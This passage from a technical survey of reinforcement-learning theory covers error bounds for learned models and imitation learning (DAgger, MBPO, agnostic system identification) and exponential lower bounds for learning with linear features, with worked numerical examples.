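A two-state example shows that no smaller bound is possible. In the real environment, the agent stays in state 1 and receives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it has a probability ε per step of moving to state 2, which gives no reward and has no exit. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the error is 4.79, close to the simple lemma's bound. For ε = 0.05, the error is 80.1, but the lemma gives 247.5, which is more than the maximum possible error of 100.

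With discounting, the model in this example behaves as if the discount factor were γ(1−ε) instead of γ. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the value of state 1 under the model is about 91 instead of 100. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this tightness that a sharper analysis won't help much and that improvements must come from a different training objective.

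### The quadratic cost of copying an expert

In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a classifier learns to predict the expert's action from the state, using only states the expert visited. Let ε be the probability that it chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the steps of the expert's episodes, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the learner's cost beyond the expert's is at most H²ε over a horizon of H steps (T²ε in their notation), and that it can grow quadratically with the horizon.

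The learner and the expert follow the same path until their first disagreement. Until then, the learner sees only the kind of states it trained on, so the chance of any disagreement in H steps is at most Hε. After a disagreement, the learner loses at most 1 per step for the rest of the episode, and so at most H in total. The expected loss is therefore at most Hε times H, or H²ε.

An example with a car on a road beside a ditch attains this bound. The penalty is 0 for each step on the road and 1 for a wrong turn and for every later step in the ditch. The expert never leaves the road. The learner takes a wrong turn at the first step with probability Hε, and if it stays on the road, it copies the expert perfectly from then on, so its average mistake rate is ε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, it lands in the ditch in 10% of episodes, each with a total penalty of 100. The average penalty per episode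 is therefore 10, exactly H²ε. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the steps, the average is about 4.9, close to the figure from the simulation lemma.

Sequence prediction has the same problem. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a 2006 example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a predictor trains with the correct previous output as its input but must use its own previous output at test time. For a mistake rate of 0.001 and a sequence of 100, his formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not spread. This happens, for instance, if the right answer is always to repeat the last binary symbol, since a wrong symbol then persists until a second mistake flips it back. Results from 2024 onwards remove the dependence on the horizon in some settings and restore it in others.

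### What DAgger changes, and what it asks of the expert

The ditch may have an easy way out that the expert would take, but the demonstrations contain no ditch, so the training data do not determine what the learner does there. More demonstrations of the same kind do not help.

Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) collects the missing data. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations of the task. Then the learner performs the task itself, the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. These steps repeat for many rounds, and the algorithm returns the policy that does best in validation.

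For the analysis, let ε be the mistake rate on the states that the learned policy itself visits. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now consider a policy that follows the learner for t steps and then the expert. Raising t by one changes a single action. That action is wrong with probability ε on average, and a wrong one costs at most u. After H such changes the expert has turned into the learner, so the extra cost is at most

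uHε

If the expert can leave the ditch in one step, u is 2, one unit for the wrong turn and one for the step in the ditch. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, DAgger's bound is 0.2, compared with 10 for behaviour cloning. If the ditch has no exit, u is 100 and DAgger's bound is no better than behaviour cloning's.

However, ε measures mistakes only on the expert's states in behaviour cloning, while in DAgger it also includes mistakes on states that the learner reached by error. A restricted policy class may contain a policy that copies the expert well on the expert's own states, but none that does so on both kinds of state. After about uH rounds, DAgger's extra cost is at most uH times the error of the best policy in the class on all the collected states, plus a constant. With a misspecified class, this bound therefore still grows linearly with the horizon, even with unlimited data.

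The method also needs more than recordings, because the expert has to be available throughout training to give the right action in states it would never have entered. Ross and colleagues tested it with both a human expert and a computer one. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human supplied the correct steering for game images, and the learner was a linear controller. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off the track.

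In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, which the learner could not see. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger learned to get unstuck and covered about 3,000 of roughly 4,250 distance units per stage. DAgger's gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, from 83.6% to 85.5% accuracy, where the only input that depends on earlier predictions is the previous letter.

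### Fitting a model when no model in the class is right

The simulation lemma requires a small error in every state, but fitting a model, like fitting a value function, controls only the average error. Ross and Bagnell (2012) worked out the consequences for a model class that may not contain the true system in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They first analysed the usual batch method, which collects data once, fits the best model and plans with it.

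Let ε be the model's average error in total variation on the data, and let costs lie between 0 and 1. For any policy π, let c(π) be the concentrability for that policy alone. If the planner finds the optimal policy π̂ of the model, its extra cost compared with the truly best policy π* is at most

( c(π̂) + c(π*) ) · γε / (1−γ)²

The bound is tight. The factor c(π*) is unavoidable, because no method can match a policy that mostly visits regions with almost no data. But c(π̂) depends on a policy that is unknown when the data are collected, and planning tends to make it large. If the model underestimates costs in some rarely sampled region, the planner sends the agent there. Sampling all states and actions uniformly limits c(π̂), but then the bound grows with the size of the state space.

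Their remedy adapts DAgger to models. In each round, half of the new data comes from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's flights, and half comes from running the current policy in the real system. The learner refits the model to all the data collected so far and plans again. If the current policy exploits a flaw in the model, the next round of data exposes the flaw. The bound becomes 2c(π*) · γε/(1−γ)², which no longer includes c(π̂). In this bound, ε is now the average error on the combined data, and with enough rounds ε approaches the error of the best model in the class on those data. With γ = 0.9, c(π*) = 2, c(π̂) = 100 and ε = 0.001 for both methods, the batch bound is 9.18 out of a possible 10, and the iterative bound is 0.36.

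The iterative method can still fail, but only if no model in the class fits the combined data, in which case the designer knows a better class is needed. A batch method can fail even when it fits its training data well.

Ross and Bagnell tested both methods on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls. In one test, the controls took effect one step late. The linear models in the class predicted the next state from the current state and controls alone, so none could represent the delay. Over 100 rounds of 100 transitions each, the iterative method learned to hover with all three exploration distributions, while the batch method succeeded with only one. The iterative method also outperformed the expert controller, whose designers had linearised the true dynamics around the hover position. Noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from that position, where a linear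 model fitted to the states it visited was more useful.

### The most accurate model can be the wrong one

Even a model fitted to the right states can fail when it predicts many steps ahead. To simulate a sequence of states, called a rollout, a planner feeds each of the model's predictions back in as the next input. After one mistake, that input may be a state that never occurs in reality, so real data provides no evidence of what the model will predict from it.

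Suppose the agent actually always stays in state 1 and earns 1 per step. From state 1, Model A predicts a move to an impossible state with probability 0.01, after which the agent never returns. Model B predicts the same move with probability 0.02, but has the agent return to state 1 on the next step. Both models predict zero reward in the impossible state. Model A has half the one-step error of Model B, but over 100 steps it underestimates the return by 36.6, while Model B underestimates it by only 1.9.

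*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) demonstrates this in a small video game called Shooter. A spaceship at the bottom of the screen fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model predicts each pixel from the current image, which does not show which way the bullseyes are moving. No model in the class can therefore predict the bullseyes correctly, though everything else is predictable. The flaw looks minor because hitting a target earns 10 points even without the bullseye bonus.

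In a rollout of the model with the lowest one-step error, the bullseyes soon appear in the wrong place. The resulting image is unlike any in the training data, so the next prediction is worse. Within a few steps the targets dissolve, and the model is useless for planning. The same class contains another model that makes the same errors on real images, and so has the same one-step error on them, but gives sensible predictions for corrupted images.

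In 2014, Talvitie introduced a training method called Hallucinated Replay, which runs the model and the environment side by side with the same actions. At each step, the model receives its own previous output as input and is trained to predict the environment's next state. The model therefore learns to return to the correct path after a mistake. Talvitie proved that the error measured this way gives a tighter bound on the error in values than one-step error does, provided that the environment is deterministic and the actions in the rollout do not depend on the state.

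Both conditions matter. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin once and the outcome then stays fixed. A perfect model simulates its own toss, which differs from the real one half the time. When the two differ, training would penalise the model for correctly predicting that its simulated coin will stay as it is.

In the experiments, training on the model's own outputs produced a good policy with moving bullseyes, where standard training failed completely. Standard training did better with fixed bullseyes, which the class could represent exactly. Training on the model's own outputs could also be unstable, because correcting a badly corrupted image can teach the model that targets appear out of nowhere, which corrupts later images further. When Talvitie used a single model for all steps, performance collapsed as the training rollouts got longer, even though the class contained a perfect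 model. Using a separate model for each step of the rollout prevented this feedback, and in practice so did keeping the training rollouts short.

### Short rollouts from real states

A planner can also avoid long rollouts. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) present model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which starts each rollout from a state the agent has visited in the real environment, runs the model for only k steps, and trains the policy on the simulated data.

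Let ε_m be the model's error in total variation on the states of the policy that collected the data, and let ε_π be the largest difference, also in total variation, between that policy and the current one. With rewards of at most 1, the true return falls short of the return estimated from these branched rollouts by at most

2 · [ γ^{k+1} ε_π/(1−γ)² + (γ^k + 2) ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ) ]

The first two terms arise because the starting states come from an old policy, and they shrink as rollouts get longer. The third is the accumulated model error, which is linear in k, whereas a full rollout has a model-error term quadratic in the effective horizon. But inside the brackets, one more step of rollout lowers the first two terms by a total of γ^k ε_π/(1−γ) and raises the third by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ), which is always more. The bound therefore favors k = 0, which means not using the model at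 all.

Janner and colleagues considered this too pessimistic. The term ε_m + 2ε_π is based on the assumption that the model's error rises as fast as the policy changes, but they measured a slower rise for models trained on more data. If ε_m′ is the model's error on the states of the current policy, then after k steps another is worthwhile as long as γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m′. For γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best rollout length is 69 steps if ε_m′ is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and none if it exceeds 0.1. The bound thus supports some use of a model, but the best length is very sensitive to ε_m′, which can only be estimated.

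The experiments used simulated robots in episodes of 1,000 steps. On the four-legged Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 environment steps as soft actor-critic, a leading model-free method, did after 3 million. On the one-legged Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, although single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. The model was still fairly accurate over 200 steps, but training on rollouts of that length worked less well, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning.

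The accuracy of learned models varies from state to state, so no single number of steps is the right limit for every rollout. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) criticises MBPO's schedule for ignoring this variation and depending only on training time. The paper instead proposes estimating the region where the model is accurate enough and stopping each rollout when it leaves that region. Some rollouts can then run for a long time, while others end almost at once.

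The practical advice had changed little by August 2026. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes learned models as often accurate over short horizons but unreliable in long rollouts, and its sample code for MBPO defaults to five steps. Such training often uses 5 to 20 times as many simulated transitions as real ones, but the real ones are still needed as a check on the model's bias.

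## Nearly correct features and exponential sample costs, 2019 to 2020

The classical bound for policy iteration, a loss of at most 2γε/(1−γ)², does not count the samples that an agent needs to estimate values to within ε. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) took up that question in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*

Du and colleagues studied the class of all linear functions of d given features of a state and action. They made the generous assumption that for every policy, not just the best one, some linear function is within ε of the policy's Q-function at every state and action. They proved that if ε is of order √(H/d) or larger, finding a good policy can still take a number of episodes exponential in the horizon H.

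The environment in the proof is a binary tree with H levels of states. The agent goes left or right in each state, and nothing is random. One of the 2^(H−1) states on the bottom level gives a reward of 1, and every other state gives 0. The agent knows everything about the tree except where the reward of 1 is.

Without features, this problem is hard. Each episode tests one bottom state. Every episode returns 0 until the agent finds the reward, so the agent can do no better than try bottom states in an order fixed in advance. To succeed with probability 0.9 wherever the reward is, it has to try 90% of them. With 30 levels there are 537 million bottom states, so the agent needs at least 483 million episodes. Accepting any policy within ½ of the optimum doesn't help, because such a policy still has to reach the reward at least half the time.

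Good features do not shorten the search in this tree, although one would expect them to let the agent generalise from the states it has tried to the ones it has not.

### Features that fit every possible answer

A simpler version of the construction has a single choice among k actions, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0. Each action has a random feature vector of length 1 in d dimensions. Although at most d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another, far more can be nearly perpendicular. The inner product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. For any β ≥ 6, the probability that its square exceeds β/d is at most exp(−β/4).

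Setting β = 8 ln k makes this probability at most 1/k² for each pair of actions. There are fewer than k²/2 pairs, so with probability at least ½, no inner product in the whole collection is larger than

ε = √(8 ln k / d)

This is a form of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result on fitting many points into few dimensions. Equivalently, d dimensions can hold about exp(dε²/8) vectors whose pairwise inner products are all at most ε. For example, 11,053 features are enough for a million actions when ε = 0.1.

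Now suppose that action 7 pays the reward, and use its feature vector as the weights. The predicted reward of any action is then the inner product of its features with those of action 7. This is exactly 1 for action 7 and between −ε and ε for every other action, whose true reward is 0, so the features fit the rewards to within ε. The same argument works for any other action, so the features can be generated without knowing which action pays. They fit all k possible reward functions equally well, and knowing that they fit therefore does not rule out any of them.

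The tree works the same way at each level. Only one state and action per level lies on the path to the reward. Under a given policy its value is somewhere between 0 and 1, and every other state and action on that level has value 0. Multiplying the feature vector on the path by its value gives weights that fit the policy's Q-function to within ε. Du and colleagues put the features for "left" and "right" in separate halves of the vector, which doubles the dimension. For 30 levels and ε = 0.1 this takes 33,272 features, and the agent still needs 483 million episodes. In general, the number of episodes is at least of the order of

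min{ number of states, 2^H, exp(dε²/16) }

Du and colleagues concluded that the problem is hard because the agent needs accurate predictions at the best action but does not know which action that is. With k equally weighted actions, predicting 0 everywhere gives a mean squared error of only 1/k, which is excellent by the standards of supervised learning but does not help the agent find the reward. Exploration in the usual sense is not the source of the difficulty, because the agent already knows where every action leads. Regression does not fail either, since a polynomial number of samples would be enough if the distribution of states and actions on which errors count were fixed in advance.

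The same tree also gives a lower bound for learned models. Even when the features can represent each transition probability to within ε, the agent needs exponentially many episodes. This accuracy is much weaker than the total-variation accuracy in the simulation lemma, because an error of 0.1 in each probability can add up to millions on a level with half a billion states. Du and colleagues note that polynomial algorithms exist when the features represent the transitions accurately in total variation.

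### The cost of accuracy in a single decision

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) removed the tree from the argument in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*. A bandit problem is a reinforcement-learning problem with one decision, in which the agent chooses an action, sees its reward and starts again. They first considered bandits without noise, where one query of an action gives its exact reward. If only one of k actions has a nonzero reward, an agent that must always find it needs (k+1)/2 queries on average, the mean position of the right action in a random list. Even with the random features above, the agent still needs this many queries, however well it uses them. The core of the exponential lower bound therefore involves no horizon, bootstrapping or shift in the states visited.

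A smaller reward is easier to hide. Let the paying action pay δ instead of 1, where δ is also the target accuracy, so that any action paying nothing falls short. To fit the rewards to within ε, the feature vectors now need inner products of at most ε/δ, a looser condition that leaves room for more of them. Lattimore and colleagues conclude that for any δ above ε, some set of features forces the agent to make at least

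½ · exp( ((d−1)/8) · (ε/δ)² )

queries. They also proved a positive result that holds for every set of features. If δ is larger than 2ε(1 + √(2d)), then at most

4d log log d + 16

queries are enough, regardless of the number of actions. For d = 801, the two formulas give the following costs.

| Target accuracy δ | Queries needed with the worst features | Queries that suffice with any features |
|---|---|---|
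| just above ε | 10⁴³ | – |
| 2ε | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | – |
| 3ε | 33,000 | – |
| 5ε | 27 | – |
| 10ε | 1.4 | – |
| just above 82ε | 0.5 | about 6,100 |

The number of queries required falls sharply as δ rises from 2ε to 5ε, but the small figures in the second column are too low. If there are exactly 801 actions and each has its own feature, the features don't help, however accurate they are, and finding the one rewarding action takes 401 queries on average. The exponential formula therefore improves on this figure only when δ is below about 3.9ε. Between about 3.9ε and 82ε, the two results don't determine the worst-case number of queries.

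Both ends of this range grow with √d. For d = 80,001, a hundred times as many features, 3.6 × 10¹⁰ queries are needed even at δ = 20ε, and the guarantee starts at 802ε. In this sense ε√d is the threshold. An agent can learn with relatively few queries if a loss of a few times ε√d is acceptable, but it may have to try almost every option if the loss must be a small multiple of ε.

The largest query counts are possible only with a similarly large number of actions, because an agent can always query every action. Needing 10⁴³ queries, for example, requires about 2.7 × 10⁴³ actions. No single decision offers that many, but 144 binary decisions in a row produce nearly as many sequences.

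### Reaching ε√d with a few well-chosen queries

The positive result depends on querying the right actions. Suppose there is one feature, equal to 0.1 for the first action and 1 for the second, and each reward may differ from the best linear fit by up to ε. If the agent queries only the first action, it has to divide the reward by 0.1 to get the weight, which turns a misfit of ε into an error of 10ε in the prediction for the second. If it queries the second action, its error in the weight is at most ε, and so is the resulting error in either prediction.

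Statisticians call the choice of queries an experimental design. Write a for the feature vector of an action, and let its reward be aᵀθ + Δ_a, where θ contains the best weights and the misfit Δ_a is at most ε in size. A design gives each action a weight ρ(a), with the weights adding up to 1. Weighted least squares then estimates θ by

θ̂ = G⁻¹ · Σ ρ(a) · reward(a) · a, where G = Σ ρ(a) a aᵀ

For an action with features b, the error that the misfit causes in the prediction is

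bᵀ(θ̂ − θ) = Σ ρ(a) Δ_a (bᵀG⁻¹a) ≤ ε · Σ ρ(a) |bᵀG⁻¹a|

The last sum is an average of absolute values, and such an average never exceeds the root mean square. By the definition of G, that root mean square is √(bᵀG⁻¹b). The prediction error is thus at most

ε · √(bᵀG⁻¹b)

The quantity bᵀG⁻¹b is large if b points far in a direction that the queried actions hardly cover, like the feature 1 in the example when the agent queries only 0.1. Its average over the design is always d, so no design can bring its maximum below d. In 1960, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that some design achieves a maximum of d. Such a design may need as many as d(d+1)/2 actions, or 321,201 for d = 801. If a maximum of 2d is acceptable, 4d log log d + 16 actions are enough, or about 6,100 for the same d.

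With that design, every estimated reward is within ε√(2d) of its best linear fit and within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the truth. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. In the worst case, it has overestimated this action and underestimated the best one, each by the full ε(1 + √(2d)), so it loses 2ε(1 + √(2d)), which is the bound.

The factor √d appears when the misfits at the queried actions all push the prediction for one action in the same direction. Ordinary regression avoids this factor because only its average error matters, whereas a learner that acts on its estimates needs an error bound for whichever action has the highest estimate.

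Noisy rewards change the cost but not the threshold. For n rounds of a noisy bandit, Lattimore and colleagues give an algorithm that repeatedly computes a design, queries it, and drops the actions that look clearly worse than the best. Its regret, the total reward lost compared with always playing the best action, is of order

√(d n log(nk)) + ε n √d · log n

*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) cites several papers showing that regret of order d√n + ε√d·n over n rounds is the best possible in various settings with uniform misspecification. The first term comes from noise and becomes negligible per round as n grows. The second grows in proportion to n because the agent may lose about ε√d in every round, however long it learns.

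Finding the design takes on the order of kd² computational steps and requires the features of every action, even though the agent then queries only a few thousand of them.

### When a small error makes features informative

The first version of Du and colleagues' paper focused on accuracies far below ε√d. According to the RL Theory lecture notes *Limits of query-efficient planning*, this made the prospects for robust reinforcement-learning methods look quite bleak. Within weeks, Lattimore and colleagues and, independently, Benjamin Van Roy and Shi Dong replied that the hardness disappears at coarser accuracies.

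Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, wanted to reconcile the new result with earlier theory in which learning with approximately linear rewards was efficient. Their algorithm keeps all the weight vectors that are consistent with the rewards seen so far, up to the allowed misfit, and queries the action on whose reward these vectors disagree most. It finds an action within δ of the best after at most 3d log(1 + 1/(dε²)) queries, provided that

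δ ≥ 2ε · (1 + √(3d log(1 + 1/(dε²))))

This is again a threshold of order ε√d, up to a logarithm, so the two lines of work do not conflict. They concern different combinations of ε and d. For a reward of 1 and k actions, the random features of the lower bound exist only if

ε√d ≥ √(8 ln k)

With a million actions, the right-hand side is 10.5. For a target accuracy of ¼, Van Roy and Dong's guarantee holds if ε√d is at most 0.01, so neither result covers values between 0.01 and 10.5. Lattimore and colleagues' bound raises the tractable limit to about 0.09, but 10.5 is still more than 100 times larger.

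Van Roy and Dong attribute the difference to how much information the features contain about the rewards. One can generate the features in the lower bound without knowing the rewards, so they cannot help to find the reward. Enough of these features can still reach any given error, because adding random features allows a closer fit to any reward function. If only a few features achieve a small error, they must contain information about this particular reward function.

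Du and colleagues' strongest claim about practice is that their lower bounds are not pathological, because "almost all feature extractors induce a hard MDP instance" in their construction. This is mathematically correct, since random unit vectors are sufficient. But "almost all" refers to features drawn at random, without regard to the task, whereas engineers choose features, or train a neural network to produce them, with the task in mind. The claim therefore doesn't establish how often features obtained in that way are uninformative.

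Yet a small error is not enough to dismiss the worry. With k actions and d features, random features can reach an error of √(8 ln k / d), so a measured error has to be compared with that value. For a million actions and 801 features it is 0.37, and a measured error of 0.01 would be strong evidence that the features carry information about the reward. For a million actions and a million features it is 0.0105, and the same measured error would be hardly better than what random features can reach. Du and colleagues pointed out that modern networks often have a very large last layer, which makes d large.

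Features that identify large differences between actions may still fail to identify small ones. In the table, with 801 features and an error of 0.01, an advantage of 0.02 can be almost impossible to find, and the guarantee rules out only losses above 0.82.

How much a misfit grows also depends on how the features are arranged. Suppose the features sort the actions into d groups, as in state aggregation, with one feature per group that equals 1 for its members and 0 for all others. The agent queries one action in each group and uses its reward as the estimate for the whole group. Every estimate is within 2ε of the truth, so the chosen action loses at most 4ε after d queries. There is no factor of √d because a misfit in one group cannot affect the predictions in another.

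Lattimore and colleagues measure this for any set of features. Consider the ratio of the largest prediction over all actions to the largest over the queried actions. For a budget of q queries, let λ be the largest possible value of this ratio when the queries are chosen to make that value as small as possible. Then q queries cannot guarantee an error bound below ε(1+λ) for all estimated rewards, but they can guarantee any bound above ε(1+2λ). For the d groups and q = d, λ is 1.

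More recent work extends this to features that are neither random nor in separate groups. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, study kernel regression, which amounts to linear regression on infinitely many features with a penalty that suppresses the less important ones. In general, the misfit grows by at most a factor of the square root of an effective dimension, which takes the place of d. If the features are sine and cosine waves on an interval, with higher frequencies always less important, the factor grows only logarithmically as the penalty shrinks. This depends on the ordering, since the paper also constructs a kernel with the same waves but irregular importance for which the factor reaches the square root.

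These results narrow the practical reach of the lower bound considerably. It holds for the worst features even when the learner may choose its own data, and random features are close to the worst, but many regular sets of features behave much better. Sparsity, where only a few weights differ from zero, also allows an agent to escape the √d factor with a number of queries polynomial in d, as Dong and Yang (2023) showed in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*

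### What a longer horizon adds

A longer horizon gives more action sequences in which to hide the reward. A single decision between two actions gives only two sequences, but 29 such decisions give 537 million. For A actions per step, the lecture notes prove two lower bounds on the number of samples needed, up to smaller factors. The bound is exponential in d when the horizon is long enough for the number of sequences, A^H, to exceed the number of nearly perpendicular feature vectors, and about A^H for shorter horizons. How well the reward can be hidden is therefore limited by whichever is smaller, the number of sequences or the number of such vectors.

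The horizon also magnifies errors that the agent repeats. Lattimore and colleagues applied their design to discounted problems with a generative model, again assuming that the features fit the Q-functions of all policies to within ε. The algorithm is approximate policy iteration, and it estimates the Q-functions in three steps:

1. Compute a design over the feature vectors of all states and actions, which selects roughly 4d log log d pairs.
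2. From each selected pair, simulate the current policy many times and average the returns, until the averages are within 2ε of the true values.
3. Extend these values to all states and actions by weighted least squares.

In the least-squares step, errors in the averages act just like additional misfit, so each round estimates the Q-function to within ε + 3ε√(2d) everywhere. Putting this into the classical bound for policy iteration gives a final loss of order

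ε√d / (1−γ)²

The number of samples is of order d/(ε²(1−γ)⁴), up to logarithms, and does not depend on the number of states or actions. The error bound has no concentrability factor, because the agent chooses its own data, but it has a factor of √d from extending a few thousand values to all the others. With d = 801 and γ = 0.9, each round may be off by 121ε and the classical bound multiplies this by 180, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 10 requires an ε below about 0.00005.

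The factor 1/(1−γ)² can be improved, contrary to what Lattimore and colleagues believed. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022) reduced the loss to order ε√d/(1−γ), up to logarithms, with about the same number of samples. An earlier algorithm had the same loss but needed more samples.

Their method changes the policy's action in a state only if the best estimated action beats the current one by more than 2ω, where the estimates are accurate to within ω. Every switch is then a true improvement, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state. Where the agent keeps its old action, it forgoes at most 4ω. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the optimum by γ and adds at most 4ω, which leaves a final loss of at most 4ω/(1−γ). Ordinary policy iteration adds up to 2γω/(1−γ) per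 round. At γ = 0.99, the bound on the final loss is 400ω for their method and 19,800ω for ordinary policy iteration.

Scherrer and Lesner had already achieved linear error growth by looping over a sequence of policies. Their method is poorly suited to this setting because the algorithm would have to evaluate policies that change over time, and features that fit the Q-functions of all fixed policies may not fit the Q-functions of changing ones. Confident policy iteration produces a fixed policy, though it needs more memory. It also works without a list of all states, using a simulator that can return only to states it has already visited.

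The remaining factor of 1/(1−γ) is necessary. Weisz and colleagues prove this by repeating the single-decision problem forever. There is one state, every action leads back to it, and one hidden action pays 2.01δ(1−γ) per step while the others pay nothing. Always choosing the hidden action earns 2.01δ in total, so a policy within δ of the optimum has to choose it more than half the time. The features need only one extra coordinate, always equal to 1, to account for the value of continuing. A target accuracy of δ in total return thus requires an accuracy of about δ(1−γ) in each decision, and the number of queries is at least

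exp( Ω( d · ε² / (δ² (1−γ)²) ) )

where Ω hides a constant factor. Suppose there are 802 features with an error of ε = 0.01, and the agent has to come within 1 of the optimum. In a single decision this target, 100ε, lies above the threshold, and about 6,100 queries are enough. At γ = 0.99, the same target can require about 26 billion.

In all of these problems, the right action can stay hidden only because ε is positive. If the features fit the rewards of a single noiseless decision exactly, querying d actions with linearly independent features determines the weights and hence every other reward, even if the feature vectors are nearly perpendicular. But as Krishnamurthy (2022) explains in *Fundamental limits for linear function approximation*, nearly perpendicular vectors can again hide the right action over several decisions, even with an exactly linear Q*, if the rewards and transitions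 that follow a wrong action give almost no information about the right one.

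## Why exact representation is not enough either, 2020 to 2026

Du and colleagues left open whether an agent can learn efficiently over several decisions when Q* is exactly linear in the given features. The agent sees only rewards and next states, so to measure Q* for an action, it would have to act optimally from the next state until the episode ends.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that exact linearity is not enough. Their agent may query a simulator at any state and action, and it has to find a good action for only one given state. Up to a constant factor, the number of queries it needs in the worst case is still at least

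min{ e^((d−1)/128), 2^H }

With 2,561 features and 29 decisions, this is about 485 million. In discounted problems, the number is exponential in d.

The construction again uses a huge set of actions with nearly perpendicular feature vectors, all available in every state. The weights of Q* are the feature vector of one of these actions. That action is the best choice, and the others are nearly indistinguishable from one another. The agent receives random rewards only at the last step, where the right action's advantage is exponentially small. The advantage multiplies with each step back towards the start. If it doubles each time and reaches ½ at the start, then 29 steps later it is about one in a billion, and the agent needs about a billion queries to see a reward that rare.

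Noise is essential to this argument. Weisz and colleagues point to a 2013 algorithm by Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy for problems with deterministic rewards and transitions. It chooses a suboptimal action at most d times, however many episodes it plays. In the new construction, only the final rewards are random, but this is enough to make the number of samples needed exponential.

Very short tasks remain feasible. For H decisions, least-squares value iteration comes within δ of the optimum after about H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² queries, up to logarithmic factors. The number of queries therefore grows like d³ for two decisions and d³⁰ for 29.

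### A fixed gap between the actions

The hard example depends on a tiny advantage at the last step, so one might rule it out by assuming that, in every state, the value of the best action exceeds that of every worse action by at least a fixed gap.

With a simulator, this assumption is enough. The agent starts at the last step and queries a well-chosen set of states and actions until all its estimates are off by less than half the gap. Its greedy choices at that step are then exactly optimal. One step earlier, it simulates each queried action and follows these optimal choices to the end, so no error from the later step carries over into its new targets. The total number of simulator calls is polynomial in d, H and one over the gap. Du and colleagues had already formalized this argument.

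An agent that learns online can't jump to a state of its choice. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proved that such an agent may need exponentially many episodes even with a suboptimality gap of 1/24.

Their example has m actions and m ordinary states, one state for each action. Each action a has a vector v(a) of length 1, and the inner product of any two different vectors lies between −1/6 and 1/6. In d dimensions there is room for about e^(d/288) such vectors. One action, a*, is the hidden right one. For two different actions a and b, write

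p(a,b) = ⟨v(a), v(b)⟩ + 1/3

which lies between 1/6 and ½. In the state that belongs to action a, the agent can do the following:

- Take a*, which pays p(a,a*) and ends the episode.
- Take some other action b, which pays −p(a,b)/3. It leads to the state of b with probability p(a,b) and otherwise ends the episode.
- Repeat a, which pays 1/8 and ends the episode.

An agent that knows a* takes it at once, so the state of b is worth p(b,a*). Going from the state of a to that of b is therefore worth

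−p(a,b)/3 + p(a,b) · p(b,a*) = p(a,b) · ⟨v(b), v(a*)⟩

This formula is linear in the features p(a,b)·v(b), with v(a*) as the weights. It also holds for a*, because v(a*) has length 1. One extra feature accounts for the reward of 1/8. Q* is therefore exactly linear, and one can write down all the features without knowing a*. The best action is worth at least 1/6 and every other action at most 1/8, which gives the gap of 1/24.

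Until the agent takes a*, its observations depend on a* only at step H, where each action's reward equals its Q-value and would reveal a*. But an episode continues from one step to the next with probability at most ½, so with H = 30 the chance of reaching step H is less than 1 in 500 million per episode. With 5,760 features, there are 485 million actions to try. In general, coming within 0.05 of the optimum takes a number of episodes exponential in the smaller of d and H.

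With a simulator, the agent could solve this example by querying the last step and working out v(a*) from about d answers. When an agent keeps a separate value for every state and action, the known numbers of samples needed with and without a simulator are nearly the same, but with linear features and a gap, they can differ exponentially.

Making the informative states easier to reach does not necessarily make learning easier. Wang, Wang and Kakade modify the example so that a* leads to a special state from which the agent can get to all the others. For each state, some policy then reaches it with certainty, but the agent must know a* to follow that policy.

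They also give two conditions under which a polynomial number of episodes is enough, whatever the number of actions. The first is that, at each step, any policy's mean squared loss relative to V* is at most a constant times the square of its mean loss. This excludes policies that are nearly perfect in most states and very bad in a few. The second is a similar restriction on the fourth moments of the features, which Gaussian features satisfy. Both conditions must hold for every policy, so a designer could hardly check them in advance.

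Both lower bounds need exponentially many actions. Later work mostly settled what happens with fewer. According to the summary in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022), a polynomial number of samples is enough if Q* is linear and the number of actions is a small constant. The number of samples needed becomes exponential once there are more actions than features.

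### Offline data and multiplying errors

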